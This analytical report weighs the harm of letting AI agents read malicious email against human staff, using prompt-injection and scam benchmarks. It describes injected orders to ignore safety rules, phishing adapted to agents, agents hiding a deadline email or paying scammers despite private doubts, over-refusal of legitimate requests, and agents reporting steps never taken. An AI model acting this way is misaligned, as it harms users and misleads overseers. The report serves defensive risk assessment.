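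Email filters have begun to check for attacks on agents as well as on people. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a customer notice, announced that from July its Defender filter would detect prompt injection in emails and quarantine the highest-confidence detections, by default for customers on its higher-priced plans. None of these companies has published a rate of malicious prompt injections per mailbox, so an organisation that needs a count of attack messages for the formula has to start with its own quarantine. It should read a sample before counting, because some of the messages may be aimed at its staff. The total will also leave out every injection the filter didn't recognise.

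## Measuring how often agents carry out a malicious request

The formula uses the chance that an agent does what the attacker wants after reading a malicious message. Testers estimate this chance with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Rates published in 2026 range from 0% to over 90%. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in the kind of attack, the number of attempts, the active safeguards and the definition of success.

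An agent that resists prompt injection may still fall for ordinary deception, and the reverse also happens. He and colleagues ran SEA, their benchmark of simulated conversations with scammers, in two versions. In the first, the scammer only deceived the agent. In the second, the scammer also inserted instructions, such as an order to ignore the agent's safety rules. These are some of the success rates on the Chinese tasks:

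| Model | Deception only | Deception plus injected instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

With a safety prompt, GPT-5.4 fell for plain deception in one of 160 tasks. Injected instructions raised the rate to 45%, which a test of plain deception alone would have missed. Opus 4.6 was misled less often when the scammer added instructions, probably because they made the scam easier to recognize.

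The 11 models rank in much the same order under both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. He et al. therefore go too far in concluding that resisting deception and resisting injection are independent abilities. Some correlation is inevitable because the second version still contains the deception, so we can't tell from these data how closely the two abilities are linked. But the models that rank differently are reason enough to test an agent on both.

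### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when they arrive in outside content. Incoming email can only carry indirect injection, which models resist less reliably. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

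Allowing more attempts can raise the measured success rate of an attack several-fold. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6; a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

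If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 79% success rate after eight attempts, but they needed 200. Some scenarios were evidently easy to exploit, while others were close to impossible however often the attacker tried. Dividing the success rate over many attempts by the number of attempts therefore doesn't give the rate for one attempt, but that rate must lie between two limits. Suppose attackers succeed within 15 attempts in 2% of scenarios. If all scenarios are equally hard, the chance per attempt is 1 − 0.98^(1/15), or 0.13%. If attacks always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, the average chance per attempt is 2%.

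The table applies this calculation to results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tests. The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The GPT figures cover 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer-use and other tool-using agents.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Possible range for one attempt |
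| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.13% to 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.18% to 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 0.19% to 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 0.38% to 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 0.59% to 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 2.1% to 27.0% |

Which column to use depends on the attacker. A criminal who sends one message to thousands of companies gets about one attempt at each agent, while someone who has chosen a particular firm can easily send it 15 emails. Claude and GPT may have been tested on different selections of attacks, so the table is a weak basis for ranking them.

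Astra did much better in OpenAI's own test, where it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, measured per query. If each query is one attempt, a failure rate of 0.21% would lead to a failure within 15 attempts at most 3.1% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks must have been harder. One likely reason is that OpenAI generated its test attacks with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also uses to train its models.

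Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. None of these figures covers the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-use scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode scans incoming content for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the success rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, so 3.7% is the better starting estimate for an organisation that runs Opus 5 in its own email software without these two layers. Even with them, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, because only 129 scenarios were tested.

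### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to compare Claude and GPT agents under the same conditions. It published the test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), alongside a study of how people review permission prompts. The testers ran 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would be irreversible and harmful outside the test, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

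| Models and mode | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

In auto mode and Auto-review, a second automated system checks the agent's actions. Codex's check stopped more than two thirds of the malicious requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude models resisted nearly all malicious requests even without a check, so this test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

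The sponsor's products did best, but withholding the scenarios from Anthropic was a real precaution. The choice of attacks could have favoured either company. The testers used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. These may work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist attacks that fooled the old one. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and GPT-6 Astra came later. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Both products tested are coding tools, which may behave differently from an email agent.

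The 720 runs make the result look more certain than it is, because they consist of 72 scenarios run ten times each. An attack that fails once will often fail the next nine times as well, so ten runs of one scenario provide much less information than runs of ten different scenarios. Counting the result as zero successes in 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of about 4% for the share of similar scenarios in which the agent is vulnerable, compared with 0.4% if all 720 runs are counted separately.

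### Emails that deceive without injected instructions

*AgentPhishing* (October 2026) tests plain deception. Its rules exclude fake system messages and attempts to override the agent's instructions. The agent acts as an inbox assistant and receives the sender, subject, text and links of one email. It then chooses an action, such as reporting the email, archiving it, clicking a link or providing information, and may draft a reply.

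The researchers began with phishing emails from public collections, some of which date from 2005. All six agents caught every one. A language model then wrote new emails and revised its method over 25 rounds, keeping a revision only if the agent did worse. The results before and after this process were:

| Agent | Detected, before | Detected, after | Complied, before | Complied, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
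| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on about 12 phishing emails, so a single email moves it by roughly eight points. But Qwen's change from complying with one email to complying with ten is too large to be due to chance. The perfect scores on old phishing emails were therefore almost useless for predicting how these agents would handle emails written to target them.

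Failing to find an attack that works on an agent is also weak evidence that the agent is safe. Gemini resisted all the emails adapted to it but complied with two of the 11 adapted to Qwen. Only Sonnet 5 detected every email adapted to any of the six agents.

The researchers then combined what had worked into one general method and tried it on nine more agents. Four of them, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max, detected less than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. All four are older or smaller models. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least ten of the 11 emails. Among these five, only Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with an email, and it did so once. The first group's results matter to organisations that use a cheap model to process a large volume of email.

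An email counts as "detected" even if the agent only archives it, ignores it or unsubscribes, so an agent that archived everything would score 100%. The results for legitimate emails help check for this. Across seven batches, GPT-5.6 reported about 20 of the 58 legitimate emails as suspicious, so part of its safety came from over-flagging ordinary mail, which would be a serious nuisance in a real inbox.

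The successful emails tended to present their request as the next step in work already under way. When the researchers switched to authority and urgency, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. Agents seem to recognise the classic warning signs of phishing, so a test made up of urgent threats would underestimate the danger.

### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

An agent can also recognise a scam and still go through with it. ScamWorld (Wu et al., November 2026) measured this using rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, along with 53 legitimate ones. Each agent started on a site with an ordinary request from its user, such as booking a rental, and had one attempt. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final action, such as paying or submitting credentials, whatever it said about the site.

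The six models were deceived in 22% of their tasks overall, ranging from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The rate was 28% for scams that asked for a payment but only 2% for those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

When asked directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the same models identified 97% of the scams and 95% of the sites that had deceived them. Testing only recognition would therefore have given a failure rate of 3%, about a seventh of the rate at which the agents went through with the scam.

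The direct question may have made the models look for signs that they had overlooked while working, so the gap doesn't prove that they knowingly went along with a scam. The logs are more direct evidence. In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before the final action. One agent noted that a site charged 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees.

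In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so neither the user nor a monitor reading the agent's messages would have seen it.

For three of the models, the researchers added one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, from about 25% to about 1%. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible lowered it by only one point. So the agents could already recognise the scams, but mostly lacked a reason to check.

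The warning also lowered the agents' task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 percentage points. If one site in 1,000 is a scam, the warning would prevent 0.24 deceptions per 1,000 tasks and leave about 30 more legitimate tasks unfinished. It may still be worth using, because a user can finish a purchase by hand more easily than recover stolen money.

Scams are probably easier to spot in ScamWorld than in reality. The researchers made sure every site showed a sign of fraud before the final action, and they had to add that sign to about half of the sites. Outside the test, a fake shop may look ordinary until the goods fail to arrive. On the other hand, most of the models were their developers' smaller versions, and larger ones might do better. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

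### A scammer who keeps talking

In SEA (November 2026), GPT-5.4 plays a scammer who can respond when the agent refuses. The scammer poses as a relative, colleague or official and talks to the agent over many turns, usually starting with a small request. The agent has access to more than 30 simulated apps, including payment services, contacts and a password manager. The 320 tasks are split evenly between Chinese and English.

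An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised transfer or leaks sensitive information. Success rates ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in the Chinese tasks, and from 38.8% to 94.4% in the English tasks. The English range excludes GPT-6, which the researchers tested only in Chinese. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more often in English (43.1%) than in Chinese (18.1%), while attacks on Gemini 3.1 succeeded more often in Chinese (52.5%) than in English (38.8%). Because the effect of language varies by model, an organisation should test its agent in the languages of its own mail.

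In the Chinese tasks, the models verified on average only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. Checking would not always have exposed the lie, because in a quarter of the tasks the agent could not reach anyone who might confirm the story, and in another quarter accomplices confirmed it. Attacks succeeded much more often when honest confirmation was unavailable.

Some of the low success rates came from agents that refused many requests, including legitimate ones. He et al. also gave the agents legitimate requests from real contacts, and GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them. The safety prompt that cut successful deception to 0.6% raised these refusals to 55%. Most other models completed over 86% of the legitimate requests but verified the request first in fewer than 28% of cases.

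Training can improve on both. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept changing its methods, the attack success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The trained model completed 87.5% of the legitimate requests and wrongly refused 5%.

The success rate is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. Adding injected instructions raised the rate for Qwen3-8B slightly, to 86.2%, but lowered its average loss per task from ¥3,536 to ¥891. The injection apparently cut short the slow escalation from small payments to large ones.

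### What counts as success

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) tested five open-source web agents on pages containing deceptive elements such as pop-ups. On average, 67.5% of these AgentBait attacks succeeded. This is one of the highest averages, partly because of how the paper defines success. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figure is a poor estimate for a current agent.

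The researchers classify each case by whether the deceptive content contradicts what the agent already knows, such as a bank's real address, and whether the attacker's goal contradicts the user's request, goes somewhat beyond it, or matches it. They count a risky action as a successful attack unless the content contradicts nothing the agent knows and the goal fully matches the request.

This definition includes some mild cases, such as agreeing to location tracking while collecting job advertisements, and can leave out serious ones. If a user asks for a television and the agent pays a convincing fake shop the advertised price, nothing contradicts the request or the agent's knowledge, so the purchase would not count here, although it would in ScamWorld.

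| Test | What the agent faces | What counts as success | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Labs | Injected instructions | An irreversible, harmful action | Safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions |
| AgentPhishing | One deceptive email | Choosing to click or give information, or drafting an unsafe reply | Carrying out the action; longer exchanges |
| ScamWorld | A scam website | Taking the final action, such as paying | Most developers' largest models; scams with no visible sign |
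| SEA | A long conversation | Any unauthorised transfer or leak of sensitive information | Second login factors; payment delays |
| AgentBait | A deceptive element on a web page | A risky action outside the user's request or contrary to known facts | Newer models; website blocklists |

### Why none of these is a rate per real email

In all these tests, the denominator is a set of attacks that researchers chose or wrote. Some of them adapted the attacks until they worked, while most phishing emails still target people. An organisation's average rate therefore depends on the mix of messages that get past its filter. If a share s of those messages targets agents, and the agent complies with a fraction a of them and a fraction b of the rest, the average is

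s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose an agent complies with 45% of adapted emails and none of the ordinary ones. If 1% of the malicious emails that the filter misses are adapted, the agent's average compliance rate across missed emails is 0.45%. If criminals switch to targeting agents and the adapted share rises to 50%, the average becomes 22.5%, although neither the agent nor the filter has changed. An organisation can estimate this share only from its own quarantine and reported misses, and it should expect the share to grow as more agents read email.

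The tests also cover different stages of an attack. ScamWorld starts with the agent on the scam site, so to estimate how often an email attack would succeed, one must multiply its rates by the chance that the agent follows the link. AgentPhishing stops when the agent chooses an action, before any later control could block it.

Finally, the success rate of real attacks can be higher than the rate in tests, because a real attacker may know more about the company than the researchers knew about their fictional users, or may keep trying after the 25th round.

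### Testing one's own agent

The best substitute for a published rate is for the organisation to test its own agent. The test needs a copy of the real setup, with the same model version, instructions, tools and safeguards, connected to a test mailbox and accounts with no real money or data.

1. Define the harmful actions in advance, using the map of the attack's path, and record the amount of money or the kind of data involved in each.
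2. Collect separate sets of injection attacks, deceptive messages without injected instructions, and legitimate messages that make similar requests. The organisation's own reported misses are a better source than old public collections.
3. Adapt some of the attacks to the agent over a fixed number of rounds, then measure the rate on new messages that played no part in the adaptation.
4. Place the messages among ordinary mail and give the agent ordinary tasks, such as summarising the inbox or paying the invoices that are due. Asking whether a message is a scam measures recognition instead of action.
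5. Score the result from the record of actions, because agents sometimes report steps they never took. Note separately whether the agent warned the user.
6. Run the test with the safeguards on to get the rate for the formula, then with them off to learn how much depends on them.

Experienced people should write at least some of the attacks. In SEA, human-written tasks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, while the best set written by a language model from a brief description succeeded 31.3% of the time. The model-written scams asked for large sums too soon and mentioned things that did not exist in the user's life. AgentPhishing shows that a language model can write effective attacks if it gets feedback from the target, so a small firm can use that method if it has no fraud specialist.

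The legitimate messages show how often the agent refuses real work and how often it causes harm without an attacker. When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, the model made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, or 4.3% when it had a policy on when to ask for confirmation. An organisation that blamed every wrong payment in its test on the attack would overestimate the attack's effect.

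The number of different messages determines how low a rate the test can establish. If the agent makes no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of messages:

| Different messages, no failures | True rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% |
| 72 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the agent carries out the malicious request in six of 300 messages, its estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The organisation should run each message several times, because the same agent may refuse it once and comply later. It should then report the average success rate per attempt, the share of messages that succeeded at least once, and the number of runs per message. Extra runs make the result for each message more reliable, but they don't increase the number of different messages tested.

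The result applies only to the version tested. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, successive models from the same company, differed by a factor of three on Gray Swan's benchmark. In ScamWorld, one added sentence nearly eliminated deception. The organisation should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the agent's tools, and include some new attacks each time.

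## Deciding whether the same miss rate is still tolerable

Suppose attackers send an organisation 1,000,000 malicious emails and its filter misses 0.1% of them, so 1,000 arrive. The organisation accepts that miss rate because it knows roughly what its staff do with such messages. If it now wants an agent to read the mail instead, it can use the expected-harm formula to compare the two arrangements.

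For people, Verizon's median click rate of 1.4% and Fortra's ratio of 37 submissions per 100 clicks give about 5.2 submitted passwords per 1,000 messages. Assuming other safeguards stop half of the attacks after that point, about 2.6 harmful cases remain.

The table is based on the assumption that the agent reads every message and that nothing stops the attack once the agent has acted. The chance that the agent takes the harmful action is the hardest number to choose, so the table uses three values. The smallest, 0.09%, is the average for the latest Claude models without permission checks in the injection test that Anthropic commissioned. The other two, 11% and 35%, are the lowest and highest deception rates on ScamWorld's fake websites.

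| | People | Agent at 0.09% | Agent at 11% | Agent at 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that arrive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions | 5.2 | 0.9 | 110 | 350 |
| Share stopped afterwards | Half | None | None | None |
| Harmful cases | 2.6 | 0.9 | 110 | 350 |

This comparison is only illustrative because its sources differ. The people received simulated phishing emails, while the Claude models faced injected instructions in coding tools. ScamWorld's agents started on the scam site, so the last two columns assume that the agent follows every link. Still, the agent's action rate alone can make it three times safer than the staff or 135 times more dangerous.

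The comparison also assumes that the agent replaces the human reader. If employees still read and act on the same messages, the agent's cases are added to theirs, and even the best agent in the table raises the total from 2.6 to 3.5.

### The break-even rate

The agent does as much harm as the people it replaces when its action rate equals

**h × u / v**

where h is the chance that a person takes the harmful action, u is the chance that nothing stops the attack after a person acts, and v is the same chance after the agent acts. With the numbers above, that is 1.4% × 37% × 50% / 100%, or about 0.26%. If later safeguards also stop half of the agent's errors, v falls to 50% and the break-even rate doubles to 0.52%. The agent at 11% would then cause 55 harmful cases, still 21 times as many as the staff.

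The miss rate doesn't appear in this expression because both readers receive the same messages. It matters if the organisation wants to keep the agent and hold the harm at 2.6 cases. With an action rate of 11%, the filter could let through only 24 of the million emails, a miss rate of 0.0024%. With an action rate of 0.09%, it could let through almost 2,900, so the organisation could tolerate a higher miss rate than before.

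A break-even rate is only as good as the human numbers behind it. Fortra's submission rate of about 2% and the 7.6% from the unwarned group in the Zurich experiment are both defensible values for h. The PayPal data suggest that about 15% of submitted passwords end in fraud, instead of the assumed 50%. With nothing stopping the agent's errors, these values give the following break-even rates:

| Chance that a person takes the harmful action | 15% of actions end in harm | 50% of actions end in harm |
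| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52% | 0.08% | 0.26% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 7.6% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

The highest value is almost 50 times the lowest. An agent that fails 11% of the time is worse than people under every assumption in the table, so the organisation can reject it as a like-for-like replacement without better data. An agent that fails 1% of the time could be better or worse, and the organisation would need its own click and incident records to tell which.

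It is also hard to show that an agent is below the break-even rate of 0.26%. If the 0.09% average covers the three Claude models in the test, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if every attempt counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 0.33%, which includes the break-even rate. To establish a lower rate with its own test, an organisation would need roughly 1,160 different messages with no failures.

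### One attempt or fifteen

Published attack success rates often cover many attempts, and using one of them as the action rate can reverse the decision. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time and attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

The formula multiplies the action rate by the number of messages, so the rate must be the chance for a single message. At 0.2%, the 1,000 messages lead to two harmful cases, slightly fewer than the 2.6 for people. Using 2.0% would incorrectly give 20, because that is the success rate for a whole series of 15.

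A rate within 15 attempts should be compared with the rate for a person who also receives 15 messages. If we use the low human estimate and assume that half of the attacks are stopped later, that person's chance of at least one harmful case is 1 − (1 − 0.0026)¹⁵, or 3.8%. Opus 5 does somewhat better than people both for one attempt and within 15. It looks eight times worse only when its rate within 15 attempts is compared with the human rate for one message. GPT-5.6 Sol does worse than people on both measures, at 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15.

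These attacks were harder than the average email, because Anthropic chose 1,130 that worked well across models. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other companies' public endpoints may have had some.

### The case for a safer agent

There are good reasons to think a capable agent could make fewer mistakes than a person. It doesn't get jet-lagged, and it can receive the sender's full address with every message, which Hunt's phone did not show him. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but adds that using one is not always feasible or cost-effective.

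Some agents already seem close. In *AgentPhishing*, Claude Sonnet 5 complied with none of the adapted emails. Urgency, a standard way to rush people into mistakes, was weakly associated with safer behaviour by the agents. Across 180 evaluations, it correlated at −0.20 with missing the phishing email and at −0.15 with complying.

In a public challenge using live email, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts all failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence, a fifth of the break-even rate. But they all targeted one assistant with one secret, and its instructions explicitly forbade revealing credentials because of an email. The result is weak evidence about whether the same assistant would pay a false invoice.

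Any advantage may shrink as attackers begin to write for agents. If an agent complies with 45% of emails adapted to agents and none of the others, its average compliance rate stays below 0.26% only while fewer than 6 in every 1,000 missed messages are adapted. For an agent that complies with 1% of adapted emails, the limit is about 260 in 1,000. The second agent is therefore much safer for an organisation that can't predict how quickly attackers will switch.

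Configuration can undo the advantage of a good model. Litvak cites human failure rates of about 9% to 20% in phishing simulations, but found that email agents could fail more than 97% of the time under some valid system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). That figure is a worst case, because Litvak searched for prompts that made the agent fail. It still means that the claim "agents are safer than people" can only be true of a particular setup, not of a model in general.

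### Attackers who try again

Expected harm is the same whether 100 messages go to 100 organisations or all go to one. But an organisation that receives all 100 faces a much greater threat than one that receives a single message. If each message has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Real success rates rise more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for that 2025 model against strong attacks:

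| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

As with Opus 4.6, the weaknesses are concentrated. When Anthropic had an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, Opus 5 with extended thinking failed in 0.54% of them. All of the attacker's successes, about 15, were in one scenario, where its success rate was about 7.5%. The average therefore understates the risk for an organisation whose setup resembles that scenario.

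People are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. More than half of the hospital's staff had clicked within eight months. An agent might make retrying easier, because it may archive two phishing emails from the same source without telling anyone, whereas a person who spotted them might warn colleagues. But failed attempts can leave evidence. David C of the NCSC expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, and he recommends logging failed tool calls to detect them doing so.

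Even weak detection helps a lot. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%, however many emails they are prepared to send. Detection helps this much only if the defenders can block the attacker, not just one address.

### One message and 10,000 identical agents

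Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same agent, and each receives the same malicious message. A 2% attack success rate can mean that each agent has an independent 2% chance of failing, or that the message has a 2% chance of working on all of them. The second case is correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail on the same input because they are alike.

| | Independent failures | Fully correlated failures |
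| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of agents misled | 200 | 200 |
| Usual result | 173 to 227, 95% of the time | None, 98% of the time |
| Bad result | More than 250, less than once in 1,000 messages | All 10,000, once in 50 messages |

The formula gives 200 in both cases. However, an insurer, a bank or the agent's developer could plan for 200 cases a week but might not survive 10,000 in an hour.

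If failures are fully correlated, an attacker who can get a copy of the agent can also raise the expected number of misled agents from 200 to 10,000. The attacker tries messages on the copy until one works, which takes about 50 tries on average, and sends only that one. If failures are independent, this testing gains the attacker nothing, because success on one copy doesn't predict success on another. OpenAI's automated attacker similarly tests each injection in a simulator before committing to it.

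Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns, because their instructions, tools and inboxes differ. The best evidence on how far attacks spread comes from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several model families. However, the researchers also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

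Attacks may transfer between models less often outside the competition, because participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for another. They also knew the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Buying agents from several developers should reduce the correlation, but probably by less than one would hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent ones. The study looked at coding errors, so the size of the effect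 may be different for phishing.

No single organisation has much reason to fix this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off because their failures are correlated. Similarly, a firm can sensibly pick the most resistant agent on the market, but if every firm picks it, a message that works against one firm's agent works against them all.

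Human errors are correlated too, since a convincing story fools many people at once. But the most effective email at the hospital got 30.8% of recipients to click, and some of the more than two thirds who didn't click could have warned the rest.

### Speed, loss per case and missing reports

An agent that processes mail on arrival leaves other defenders less time to act. In the PayPal study, just under 38% of victims reached the phishing page after its address had appeared in a feed, so a blocklist could still have protected some of them. If 10,000 agents had opened the link within a minute of delivery, a blocklist could have protected almost none of them. Opening links sooner raises the formula's probability that nothing stops the attack afterwards, so an organisation shouldn't reuse the value it estimated for people.

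Loss per case matters just as much as the number of cases. The FBI's figures give an average of $1,130 per phishing complaint, so the 2.6 human cases would cost about $2,900. For the agent to cost no more than that, its average loss per case must stay below these limits:

| Agent's action rate | Cases per 1,000 messages | Highest average loss per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% | 0.9 | $3,250 |
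| 0.2% | 2 | $1,460 |
| 1% | 10 | $290 |
| 11% | 110 | $27 |
| 35% | 350 | $8 |

An agent with access to the company's bank account could easily exceed the first limit. Business email compromise costs $123,000 per complaint on average. At that loss, even the agent that fails 0.09% of the time would cost about 38 times as much as the staff. An organisation that gives an agent payment access should compare it with the employees who currently make payments, using the same loss figure for both.

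People also report about a tenth of the phishing emails they receive, so 1,000 missed messages would produce about 100 warnings. An agent produces none unless someone has set it up to report, and its user may not see anything to report either. In 34 of the 41 competition scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's reply also hid it. In one, the agent marked an email about a critical contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user could miss the deadline.

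Because the agents are alike, if one reports an attack, the developer can protect every copy at once, which is impossible with human readers. After OpenAI's own tests produced the resignation-letter attack, the company gave all Atlas users a more resistant model. The Decoder notes that the updated agent recognised the injection and asked the user what to do. In a real attack, though, the first reports might arrive only after most of the copies had acted.

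### Does the comparison with scams hold?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims for people to trust an agent as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security. In March 2026 it compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so ordinary software limits the refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and building those.

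The calculation supports the part about limiting losses. Capping an agent's losses at $290 per case compensates for a 1% failure rate, and the cap works even against new attacks. But an attack that can't be eliminated isn't necessarily tolerable, because a problem that is never fully solved could have a failure rate of 0.09% or 35%.

The comparison with staff is weakest when many agents can make the same mistake at once. A refund limit of $100 works well when one worker in a hundred falls for a given scam. If 10,000 identical agents each pay $100 because of the same message, the loss is $1 million, even though no agent has exceeded its limit. Agents therefore also need a limit on the total that all copies can send to one recipient, which human teams may not need. Freezing payments to a new recipient after the first 20 would reduce that loss to $2,000.

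The Decoder rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can address, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. It says treating them alike shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

However, developers have so far had more success training models to resist attacks than employers have had training staff. The best randomised result for phishing training was a reduction of 1.7 percentage points. According to Anthropic, the success rate of browser attacks on models using extended thinking, without additional safeguards, fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5.

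The Decoder's argument about responsibility is stronger. OpenAI's advice to users, which includes reviewing confirmation requests carefully, can reduce expected harm, but it also makes the user do part of the work that the agent was supposed to take over. Apart from what better instructions achieve, only the developer can lower the model's own action rate, which raised the result from 0.9 cases to 350.

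The Decoder wrote that agents were unfit to handle transactions, citing Opus 4.5's failure against targeted attacks more than three times in ten. That figure matches the 33.6% success rate for attackers within ten attempts, whereas the rate for a single attempt was 4.7%. The conclusion was still reasonable at the time, because 4.7% is 18 times the break-even rate. After Anthropic published its results for Opus 5, The Decoder wrote that the model may have solved the problem for browsers.

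### Is 99% a failing grade?

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. Willison answers the objection that no security fix works every time with the example of SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The standard defence, parameterised queries, keeps commands and data separate. It stops the attack completely when developers apply it correctly, and they can fix any mistakes they make in applying it.

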